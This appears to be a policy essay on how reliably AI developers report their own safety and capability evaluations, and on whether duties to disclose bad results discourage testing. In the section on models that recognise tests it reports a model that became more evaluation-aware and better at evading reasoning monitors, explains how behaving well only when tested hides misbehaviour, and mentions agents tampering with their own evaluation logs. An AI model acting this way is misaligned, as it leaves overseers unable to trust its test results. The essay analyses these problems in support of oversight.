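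The site's operators published their testing policy in December 2024, which the researchers believe was partly because Cohere had begun asking questions. The operators tightened the policy in April 2025, after it emerged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters rather than the version it released. Singh and colleagues wanted them to also publish every score permanently and cap private versions at, for example, three at a time. Companies still tend to report their best result, but some now disclose that they do. OpenAI states that its published scores are the maximum at any effort level, so readers at least know the scores were selected.

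In a dangerous-capability test, a low score favours the developer. Suppose a model's true score is 50 and its developer treats any score of 45 or more as dangerous. Staff test the model in ten independent set-ups, and each result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points. On average, the lowest of the ten results will be 1.54 standard deviations below the true score, or about 42 (50 − 1.54 × 5). If the developer reports only that result, a dangerous model will appear to be safely below the threshold.

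This model would score below 45 on a single test only 16% of the time, but it will do so on at least one of the ten about 82% of the time. The average of all ten would fall below 45 less than once in a thousand attempts, so the company already has the data it needs to reach the right answer.

This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers who expect the model to be safe may sincerely conclude that the higher scores came from badly configured set-ups. Readers need all ten scores, or at least the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. Requiring only the highest score would not be enough. It may be the closest to the truth if some set-ups failed to bring out the model's ability, but if the differences are only noise, it will average about 58 and exaggerate the danger. The Arena case concerned a score that companies wanted to be high, so it is not evidence that any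 developer has selectively reported the results of a danger test.

### Results that never appear

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve had published tests of their flagship model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested its risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Results published later did not count. Three had published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

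Few companies released enough information for outsiders to check even the published results. Two released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers couldn't tell whether a model had solved the questions or memorized the answers.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The researchers had changed many of the questions, and only seven companies submitted reports on themselves, down from 14. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents. The range of scores is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business.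 Its example may not fully apply to other companies, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want such details, and doesn't build frontier models.

The index covered flagship models as of May 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. The transparency reports the law requires should have closed part of the gap. A company that has assessed catastrophic risks under its framework could no longer lawfully release a model in California without publishing anything, as xAI did with Grok 4.

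Outsiders tend to report in more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on subjects such as bias, privacy and energy use. A report scored 0 on a subject for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

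Part of that difference comes from how the researchers found their material. They found outsiders' work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a study that ignored them would not have turned up, but a developer's report scored zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not the test's quality.

Changes within a single company are better evidence because fewer other things vary. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for several models up to Llama 2, so it evidently knew how to, but it reported them only vaguely for the latest model in the study. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

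Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies stay silent about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the comments fit the pattern in the reports. Other gaps exist because researchers lack reliable ways to measure certain effects, including some privacy risks.

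Models that anyone can download often come with little useful safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters of the 500 had specific safety information, but this was often only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with nothing about how the model was tested or what went wrong. More popular models did not have fuller documentation, so demand from users doesn't seem to solve the problem. The frontier AI laws of California and the EU don't help with models trained below their computing thresholds.

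Some results arrive too late to inform a developer's decision to start using a model internally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reports the grades that seven outside experts gave nine AI companies, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that external testing for dangers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so its candour makes it look worse than rivals that may have done the same.

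### Conclusions the tests can't support

A developer can publish every result and still claim too much. A human uplift trial, like the hypothetical developer's three novice studies, is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model under review, and that almost none had their safety evaluations independently reviewed.

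Without a trial, a developer has to infer what novices could do with a model's help from indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to written questions. This evidence can overstate or understate how much the model would help them. A model might answer the questions well but be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, or it might answer many of them badly but supply the one step on which a novice is stuck.

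The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the index's 37 measures is whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The index's overall grades therefore partly reflect agreement with the institute's views. This objection applies less to the finding about trials, because it concerns a fact that companies could dispute, and five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire. However, the finding covers only evidence up to early June 2026 and one flagship model per company, and a company may have run a trial on a different model.

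Testers can also miss a dangerous ability if they don't try hard enough to bring it out, which is called weak elicitation. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with structured elicitation. One of its reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had weak elicitation and no data on whether the model could do AI research.

The number of attempts testers allow can be enough to reverse a conclusion about whether a model is dangerous. A model that completes a hacking task 5% of the time may look harmless if testers let it try only once. An attacker who can try 50 times would have about a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The 5% figure is accurate, but it doesn't support a claim that the model is of little use to hackers.

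A test with no failures doesn't rule out rare faults. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At ten million tasks a day, 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures daily. The developer could truthfully report that it saw no failures, but this wouldn't show that the model never fails. Real tasks may also be harder or stranger than the tests, in which case the failure rate in use could exceed 0.3%.

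After a test, someone must decide whether the result crosses a threshold, and few companies have settled in advance how to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might have challenged a convenient reading of the results.

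Those are demanding standards for a young field, but a company that combined the best practices already present in the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. The shortfall was greatest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where companies could copy other industries without waiting for better science. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

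A vague threshold lets staff decide what it means after seeing the result. A framework might require more safeguards if a model gives novices "significant" help, and a trial might then show their success rate rising from 10% to 14%. The staff deciding whether this is significant will know that saying yes delays the launch. If the company had written "three percentage points or more" beforehand, they would have much less room to persuade themselves that it isn't. Judgement doesn't always favour the company. OpenAI, for example, treated gpt-5-thinking as a High biological risk without definitive evidence. But METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey showed that the wording of a question can nudge people towards the reassuring answer.

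The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 thresholds were still rarely quantitative, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. A threshold that changes with the competition can't support a claim that a model is safe, because the model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a less safe one. There may still be a commercial case for such a threshold, and perhaps a safety case if pausing would only let a less careful competitor take the lead.

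### Faulty tests and models that recognise them

For about 18 months, AI companies used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It gives a model a real problem from a software project and runs automatic tests on the solution. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to correct faults in an earlier version. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, so an error in the benchmark could affect its judgement of risk as well as its advertising.

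In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that companies stop relying on SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had been trained on some of the problems.

Faulty tests and leaked problems distort scores in opposite directions. If the tests for a tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer will score 90%. Problems that leaked into the training data raise scores, because the model may reproduce a memorized solution that it could not have worked out. A score of 80% might therefore be too low, too high, or accurate only because the two errors cancel out.

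Training on material that resembles a test can also raise a score a great deal, even if no question has leaked. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A developer could report the higher figure in good faith and still mislead customers about how much the model had improved.

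OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement benchmark. In eight months, frontier models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3%. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too, using software that flags probably faulty tasks by reviewing models' attempts and failures.

This episode partly supports the case for self-assessment, because OpenAI looked for faults in a test it had published and made its findings public. However, other companies and researchers had the same benchmark and could have exposed the faults if OpenAI had kept quiet. Outsiders can't do that with a private test, such as the one behind Astra's disputed hallucination rate.

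People are also more likely to look for mistakes in results they dislike. If a model scores alarmingly high on a test of dangerous capabilities, staff will probably check the grading before they delay a launch, but they may not think to check when faulty grading makes the model look harmless. Honest mistakes can therefore bias the record, because the company corrects more of the ones that make the model look dangerous.

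Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because the test itself may be sound. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which would normally suggest that its behaviour had hardly changed.

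But a steady score can hide worse behaviour if the newer model recognises more of the tests as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises half of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It will misbehave in 5% of the tests. If its successor also scores 5% but recognises three quarters of the tests, the successor misbehaves in 20% of real tasks, twice as often as the first model. These numbers are invented, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but the score alone can't show whether the newer model is the same or worse.

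Developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this fails if the model notices the test and doesn't write that down. They can also build tests from records of real use, which should be harder to recognise. AI agents have interfered with the records of their own evaluation, so even an honest developer can't always trust its logs.

### Which remedy fits which failure

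Neither a disclosure duty nor an outside tester would cure every one of these failures.

| Failure | Disclosure duty | Outside tester | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many scores | Cures it, if the duty covers every run | Helps by repeating the test | A complete log of runs |
| Leaving out a recorded result | Cures it, if the company complies | Helps only with access to records | Penalties for losing records |
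| Never testing for a risk | Doesn't help | Cures it, with enough time and access | A legal minimum set of tests |
| Weak elicitation | Helps if the set-up is public | Cures it, with enough skill and access | More attempts and better tools |
| A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Helps readers to notice | Usually cures it | Clearer claims |
| A vague threshold | Doesn't help | Doesn't help much | A number fixed before the test |
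| A faulty benchmark | Helps if outsiders can see the questions | Helps only if the tester checks it or uses another | Regular audits of the benchmark |
| A model that recognises tests | Doesn't help | Helps only with unfamiliar tests | Evidence from real use, and better methods |

A rule requiring developers to publish all their benchmark questions would help outsiders find faulty ones, but it would also make the questions more likely to leak into the next model's training data and distort its results. A developer could avoid this by showing the questions privately to an auditor, or by publishing them only after retiring the test.

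Outside testing can't always replace disclosure by the developer. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used to train the model. Unless the developer publishes that figure, outsiders can't reliably estimate how much energy the training used. They also can't reliably estimate how many set-ups the developer tried before choosing one, unless it discloses the number.

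*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its second level of assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. This should help them find omitted results and weak arguments, but it would help much less with a model that recognises when it is being tested. An auditor who uses the developer's methods will get the same falsely reassuring result, and the agreement between them would make people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

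Few of the failures documented here required anyone to lie, so heavy penalties for false statements would not prevent most of them, including weak elicitation, vague thresholds and faulty benchmarks. Rules about which runs developers must record and which thresholds they must set in advance would prevent more of these failures, and would also make deliberate deception easier to prove.

### What would show that developers' results are reliable

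Some evidence supports the developers' own results. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and its findings matched the companies'. To extend this check beyond two models and one kind of risk, outsiders could repeat a random sample of each developer's published tests in the same set-ups. If the developer's errors are random, they should make the model look better about as often as they make it look worse.

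Twenty repeats would be enough to reveal a strong bias. If the developer's figure were more flattering in 16 of the 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 0.6% of the time. If the differences were small and went both ways, readers would have good reason to trust the developer's published results, though they would still know nothing about the unpublished ones.

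Before testing a model, a developer could register its tests by sending a regulator a dated list of the tests, set-ups and thresholds it planned to use. Anyone with access to the list could later compare it with the model report to find tests that went unpublished. A developer that accounted for every planned test across several releases, including those with embarrassing results, would deserve much more trust than one with a long but unverifiable system card. A developer could still run unregistered trials first and register only the tests it expected to pass, so the regulator would also need a record of earlier runs.

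Neither method would show whether the tests can detect a danger. To check that, outsiders could train models with hidden abilities or bad habits that appear only in certain conditions, then give them to the developer's testing team without saying what to look for. If the team found 18 of 20, its true success rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%. A team that found only five should not tell the public that a model lacks a dangerous ability just because its tests didn't find one.

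Once companies set numerical thresholds, researchers could also check whether published scores cluster just on the safe side of them, as the false pollution readings did in Gujarat. This would take years because there are so few frontier models, and a cluster might be innocent if engineers had deliberately limited the models to stay within the threshold.

A model that recognises tests could defeat all of these checks. The best evidence against this would be a close match between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. A developer could have people review a random sample of real tasks, with suitable privacy protections for users, and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in its tests. If it found problems in 1% of tests but 4% of comparable real tasks, it would know that its tests understated the rate of misbehaviour, and roughly by how much.

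## Whether a duty to report bad results makes companies test less

A company that must report whatever it finds can avoid reporting bad results by not testing for them or not recording them. If many developers did this, a disclosure duty would leave both the public and the developers knowing less than before. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that disclosure rules for AI may be self-defeating, but they still encourage lawmakers to consider adverse event reporting.

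### When buyers treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who knows a product's quality may reveal it without any legal duty. Suppose buyers know that every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, that all scores are equally likely, and that nobody can fake one. If every developer scoring below 50 withheld its score, buyers would expect the withheld scores to average 25. A developer that scored 45 would then benefit from publishing. Once everyone above 25 had published, the average withheld score would fall to about 12, so a developer that scored 20 would publish too. This would continue until only the lowest-scoring developer had nothing to gain by publishing.

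If frontier AI worked like this, a disclosure duty would be unnecessary. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent seller knows anything. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound, and worth $100 million, or flawed, and worth $20 million. An untested model is then worth $60 million on average. Outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the developer has tested its model, and know that developers publish only good results. Two thirds of silent developers will then have untested models and one third will have flawed ones, so outsiders will value a silent developer's model at about $47 million. A developer that knows its model is flawed gains about $27 million by hiding the result.

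Outsiders know that frontier developers test their models, but they usually don't know which tests a developer ran. For any particular adverse result, Dye's assumption is therefore more realistic than Grossman's and Milgrom's.

### How compulsory disclosure can stop testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who must first decide whether to test. They concluded, paradoxically, that sellers will test and disclose unless disclosure is compulsory.

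Suppose a test of the same model costs 5. If the law requires disclosure and everyone obeys, a developer that publishes nothing can't have tested, so outsiders value its model at 60. A developer that tests must publish the result, which leaves its model worth 100 half the time and 20 the other half. That averages 60, or 55 after paying for the test, so no developer tests and the public learns nothing.

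Without the duty, a developer that publishes no results might be hiding a flaw. If outsiders assume that it is, they value its model at 20. Testing still yields 55 on average, so every developer tests. Those with sound models publish their results, and outsiders correctly conclude that the other models are flawed.

Outsiders would be wrong to keep valuing every silent developer's model at 60. If they did, a developer could test in secret, then publish a good result and receive 100, or withhold a bad one and receive 60. That averages 75 after the cost of the test, compared with 60 for not testing, so every developer would test and the silent ones would all have flawed models. This reasoning assumes that outsiders know every developer could have run the test for 5. If some developers couldn't, silence would again be ambiguous, as in Dye's model.

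A duty to test changes the result. Suppose the law fines developers who release untested models, and the fine averages 10 across all offenders, including those who aren't caught. An untested model now brings in 50, so testing is more profitable. Any average above 5 would be enough, but if inspectors caught only one offender in five, the fine itself would have to exceed 25.

| Rule | Return without testing | Average return with testing | What happens |
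|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, with silence read as a flaw | 20 | 55 | Everyone tests; sound models stand out |
| Compulsory disclosure | 60 | 55 | Nobody tests |
| Compulsory disclosure and testing, with an average penalty of 10 for not testing | 50 | 55 | Everyone tests and publishes |

Some companies will break a disclosure law if they think they can get away with it. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. In the example, suppose that outsiders still value silent developers' models at 60 and that a developer hiding a flaw expects to pay 10 in fines. Testing then yields 70 on average, compared with 60 for not testing, so the developer tests but hides any bad result. If the expected fine rises to 40, the developer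 gains nothing by hiding a flaw. Testing then yields only 55, so the developer stops testing. Raising fines for concealment without also requiring tests could reduce testing.

AI laws may be a long way from enforcement that strict. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what laws require AI companies to disclose about their training data and the means of ensuring those disclosures are accurate. A duty to report bad results with a similar gap would be unlikely to deter many companies from testing, but it wouldn't reveal much either.

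### Why AI developers would still run many tests

The developer in the example tests only to impress outsiders, but real developers also test to find faults they can fix. Suppose a repair costs 10 and makes a flawed model sound. A developer that tests will then always end up with a sound model. After paying for the test and, half the time, the repair, it will have 90 on average, compared with 60 if it doesn't test. It would test even if disclosing the original flaw put some customers off, as long as they valued the repaired model at more than 40.

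However, this assumes that customers will pay more for a model without the flaw. Most customers would pay just as much for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Finding that ability would bring the developer little extra revenue, and disclosing it might bring delays, expensive safeguards and lawsuits. A disclosure duty is therefore most likely to discourage tests for harm to people other than the customer, which are the tests the public most needs. Developers have other reasons to run these tests, including staff concern about the dangers and fear of being blamed for a disaster.

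A developer can also keep testing but do it less thoroughly. It might allow the model fewer attempts, use a weaker harness, or choose a test that reveals less. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail ones. A developer worried about disclosure might similarly choose a test showing only that its model stayed below a danger threshold over one showing that the model was 95% of the way there. It could then truthfully disclose everything it knew. Counting tests would not detect this loss of thoroughness.

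### Chemical companies and the 1991 amnesty

American chemical companies have had a duty to report bad results since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires them to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The information doesn't have to prove the risk. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) made clear that a company may not discount a statistically significant rise in tumours in an animal study on the grounds that other evidence looks reassuring. The duty therefore resembles the English rule for prosecutors, but it applies to a company's own research.

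By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were wrongly explaining away serious findings. Companies complained that the high penalties for late reporting discouraged searches of old files. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so withholding a study for ten years could in theory have cost a company about $91 million.

EPA responded with a one-time amnesty. A company that searched its files and handed over everything it should have reported would pay $6,000 for each study, or $15,000 if the study involved effects in humans, up to a total of $1 million. At the $6,000 rate, a company would reach that cap with 167 studies and could submit any others for free. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that didn't join.

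Under the amnesty, 123 companies made about 10,500 submissions, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017). That was just over half of the 20,070 notices EPA received between January 1977 and November 2015. Companies had evidently left thousands of results in their files for years, despite the duty to report them. Some of this was probably due to honest disagreement about what the law covered. The rules are still confusing. 3M recently complained that many parts of EPA's guidance are ambiguous, and EPA agreed to update it, according to EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*.

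The amnesty is good evidence that a disclosure duty alone can leave many bad results unreported. It is weaker evidence about whether the duty makes companies test less. The companies had run these studies and kept the records, so the duty hadn't stopped their research, but nobody knows how many more studies they would have run without it.

Later figures don't suggest a collapse in testing. By mid-December 2025 the total had reached 25,222 notices, according to a 2026 update of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. That works out to about 510 a year in the last decade, compared with roughly 250 a year before, excluding the amnesty. If the duty had steadily driven companies away from testing, reports should have fallen. The comparison is rough, though, because in 2016 Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests, and companies may have become better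 at reporting.

The duty also doesn't require companies to look for risks, and for decades many didn't. In 2005 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them to EPA for review. A 1997 study by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that most of the chemicals in heaviest use lacked even basic safety test results in the public record. Industry then agreed to test 2,800 of them at a cost of $500 million to $700 million, according to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*.

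This looks like the outcome Matthews and Postlewaite predicted, but cost could explain it just as well. The industry's estimate comes to about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, a lot to spend on a test that the law doesn't require and customers don't ask for. Whatever the cause, requiring companies to report what they found didn't get the chemicals tested. The GAO noted in 2009 that European Union law, by contrast, generally requires companies to provide health data on the chemicals they produce.

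Fines can also lead companies to hand over old studies. In 2001 the lawyer Rob Bilott gave EPA internal documents from DuPont about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. In 2005 EPA fined DuPont $10.25 million for failing to report the risk, according to a timeline by EWG, a campaign group. The next year DuPont began handing over old studies of rats that had inhaled various substances. It submitted 176 and classed 57 as reportable under section 8(e), according to an EPA case record in AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*. DuPont later paid $3.3 million over those 57, or about $58,000 each. That was far below the legal maximum but almost ten times the amnesty's basic rate, so another company with old studies might have decided to withhold them and hope for a second amnesty.

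EPA hasn't always made good use of what it receives. It stopped publishing the notices in 2019 and resumed only in January 2022, according to EPA (2022). Inside TSCA's *EPA Touts Trump Improvements To Clear Chemical Risk Notification Backlog* (2025) reported that EPA later built up a backlog of more than 3,000 notices, and that staff flagged 920 of them as high interest when they cleared it in 2025. When reports go unread, companies have less to fear from filing them, but the public also benefits less.

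### Drug trials before and after compulsory reporting

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were reported as negative or questionable.

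A 2007 law required sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues examined 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of them and had met the deadline for 41%. At the time, the FDA had not fined anyone for missing the deadline. In 2022 Turner's team published a follow-up on four newer antidepressants, which found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. This was a large improvement, though the law may not have been the only reason.

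These figures show that compulsory reporting can reveal more bad results even when enforcement is weak. They can't show that it has no effect on testing, because US law also requires companies to run trials before selling a new drug. A duty to report would be more likely to discourage optional research, such as a comparison between an approved drug and a cheaper rival. Dahm, González and Porteiro predicted in 2009 that full transparency would discourage some trials by reducing what companies gain from them. The number of registered trials has grown greatly since 2007, but larger research budgets and wider registration could hide a fall in optional trials.

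GlaxoSmithKline's experience shows why managers who must disclose results might decide against optional trials. In 2004 the company settled a lawsuit by New York State, which accused it of concealing trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski drew on that website to combine 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among people taking it. Sales collapsed. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug, after experts re-examined a larger trial that did not confirm the danger. Disclosure had let outsiders notice a possible danger that no single small trial could reveal, but it had also cost the company heavily in lost sales, on evidence that later looked weaker.

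### What happened when juries saw Meta's research

The most recent warning to companies is a pair of verdicts against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had failed to protect children from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harming a young woman's mental health, and found that the companies knew their design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026).

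Meta's own research was important in both trials. The internal material behind the Los Angeles verdict included a 2019 presentation stating that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. Other documents described a study that Meta had stopped, which suggested that people who used Facebook less became less depressed and anxious. Meta's lawyers replied that some of the research was outdated, misleading and taken out of context, according to *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026).

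The Los Angeles jury first awarded $3 million in compensation. Jurors then added punitive damages, which raised the total to $6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). In California a plaintiff can win punitive damages only by proving malice, oppression or fraud, so evidence of what a company knew can greatly increase the amount it must pay. Meta appealed in July. In August a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, as Gil (2026) reported in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*.

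Meta later faced much larger sums. It agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle states' claims about teenagers' mental health, and in October it received a $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about privacy, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026). Meta expects to win its appeal against the penalty, and legal experts expect a court to at least reduce it.

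An executive could conclude from this that it is safer not to study harm. Vanian (2026) reported in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that a company's own studies of its users can count against it. According to Tech Defused, Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both cases, said that Facebook's researchers were once fairly free in their work but no longer seemed to be.

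In September 2025, before the verdicts, The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had told Congress about rules for sensitive research that the company introduced after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They said Meta had advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their work, and to describe findings more vaguely. Meta called this a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. If the employees are right, Meta kept doing research but made it less useful as evidence, and probably less useful to its own managers.

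There is little evidence of a wider decline. Some technology companies have cut safety research teams and restricted outside academics, but they were cutting many other jobs too. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that the verdicts were making companies refocus on children's safety, and quoted a prediction that companies would make sure they understood their platforms. Nobody has published a count of studies before and after the verdicts.

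Avoiding internal research wouldn't have fully protected Meta either. Outside researchers and a former Meta executive were key witnesses in New Mexico, according to *C4D and the Courts* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a group whose own members testified. A company can also be liable for negligence over dangers it should have known about. And the New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading the public, which Meta could have avoided by being open about what it had found.

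Meta had no general duty to publish its research, but the threat of lawsuits and leaks was enough to make research risky. AI developers already face the same threat. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI are defending lawsuits over harm to chatbot users, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*, and Olson expects records of internal warnings and testing to shape how judges and juries decide AI cases. A disclosure duty would therefore add to an existing reason not to test, to a degree that would depend on how the law treated the results.

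### How the law could keep companies testing

Compulsory testing is the most direct remedy because it stops companies from avoiding bad results by not testing. But a developer could comply by running a weak test, so the law would also need to set a minimum effort, such as the number of attempts and the quality of the tools. Lawmakers who don't want to choose tests could instead make untested models less valuable, for example by requiring developers to treat them as dangerous, and apply the matching safeguards, until there is good evidence that they aren't. In the numerical example, this would lower the value of an untested model from 60 towards 20, and testing would again be worthwhile for the developer.

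An amnesty could help when a new reporting duty begins. Developers will have old results that they would rather not explain, and the chemical amnesty shows that a small, predictable charge can get companies to report thousands of them. Its success also depended on the threat of much larger fines for companies that stayed out. Repeated amnesties would be a mistake, since companies would learn to wait for the next one.

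Lower penalties for prompt reporting can work permanently. Since 1995 the EPA has waived most or all of the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it quickly and corrects it. Similarly, an American pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. An AI developer could face no penalty for finding a bad result if it reported the result within days, but a large fine for hiding one. That fine must account for the chance that a hidden result is never discovered. If outsiders discover one hidden result in ten, a $50 million fine costs a developer $5 million on average for each result it hides, and the developer would save money by hiding any result that would cost more than that to disclose.

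Limits on the use of reports in lawsuits are harder to get right. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would keep a developer's report out of court, but probably not the original test logs. Reporting a bad result would therefore leave the developer no worse off, but the logs could still be used against it, so most of the fear of testing would remain.

Lawmakers could remove more of that fear by keeping the tests themselves out of court, but companies could then protect damaging evidence by calling it a safety test. Under such a rule, the Los Angeles jury might never have seen Meta's research. Protecting only the report is a better compromise, especially if the law also requires the test.

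Penalties for destroying records are necessary because a company that can't avoid a test may try to avoid keeping the results. Federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. In civil cases, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Neither rule helps much if a company never made a record. An AI law could require evaluation software to log each run automatically, and could treat a missing log as a failed test. Developers would then gain nothing by leaving out a log, for the same reason that sellers gain nothing by staying silent in Grossman's and Milgrom's model.

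### How to find out what AI developers would do

Developers have kept looking for problems in their models since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's own tests led it to warn about Astra's cyber capabilities and to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. This is limited evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that developers would stop testing. But we can infer little from it about a broader duty, because SB 53 lets developers choose their tests and often requires nothing until release.

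Measuring how much developers test before and after a stronger law takes effect would give a better answer. Comparing states wouldn't work, since a developer normally tests a model once for the whole country. Researchers could compare tests that the law covers with tests that it doesn't. Suppose a developer used 10,000 hours of computing time per model on each kind before the law. If the covered tests then fell to 7,000 hours while the others stayed at 10,000, the law would be the most likely cause. Researchers would also need to check the number of attempts and the strength of the harness, because a developer could keep the hours the same but make the tests easier to pass.

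This requires figures from before the law takes effect, so a legislature would have to start collecting them early. Colorado's abandoned duty would have been a chance to do this for software that makes decisions about people. Evaluators working inside companies could also interview staff confidentially and ask whether anyone had told them not to run a test, to stop one early, or to keep a finding out of writing.

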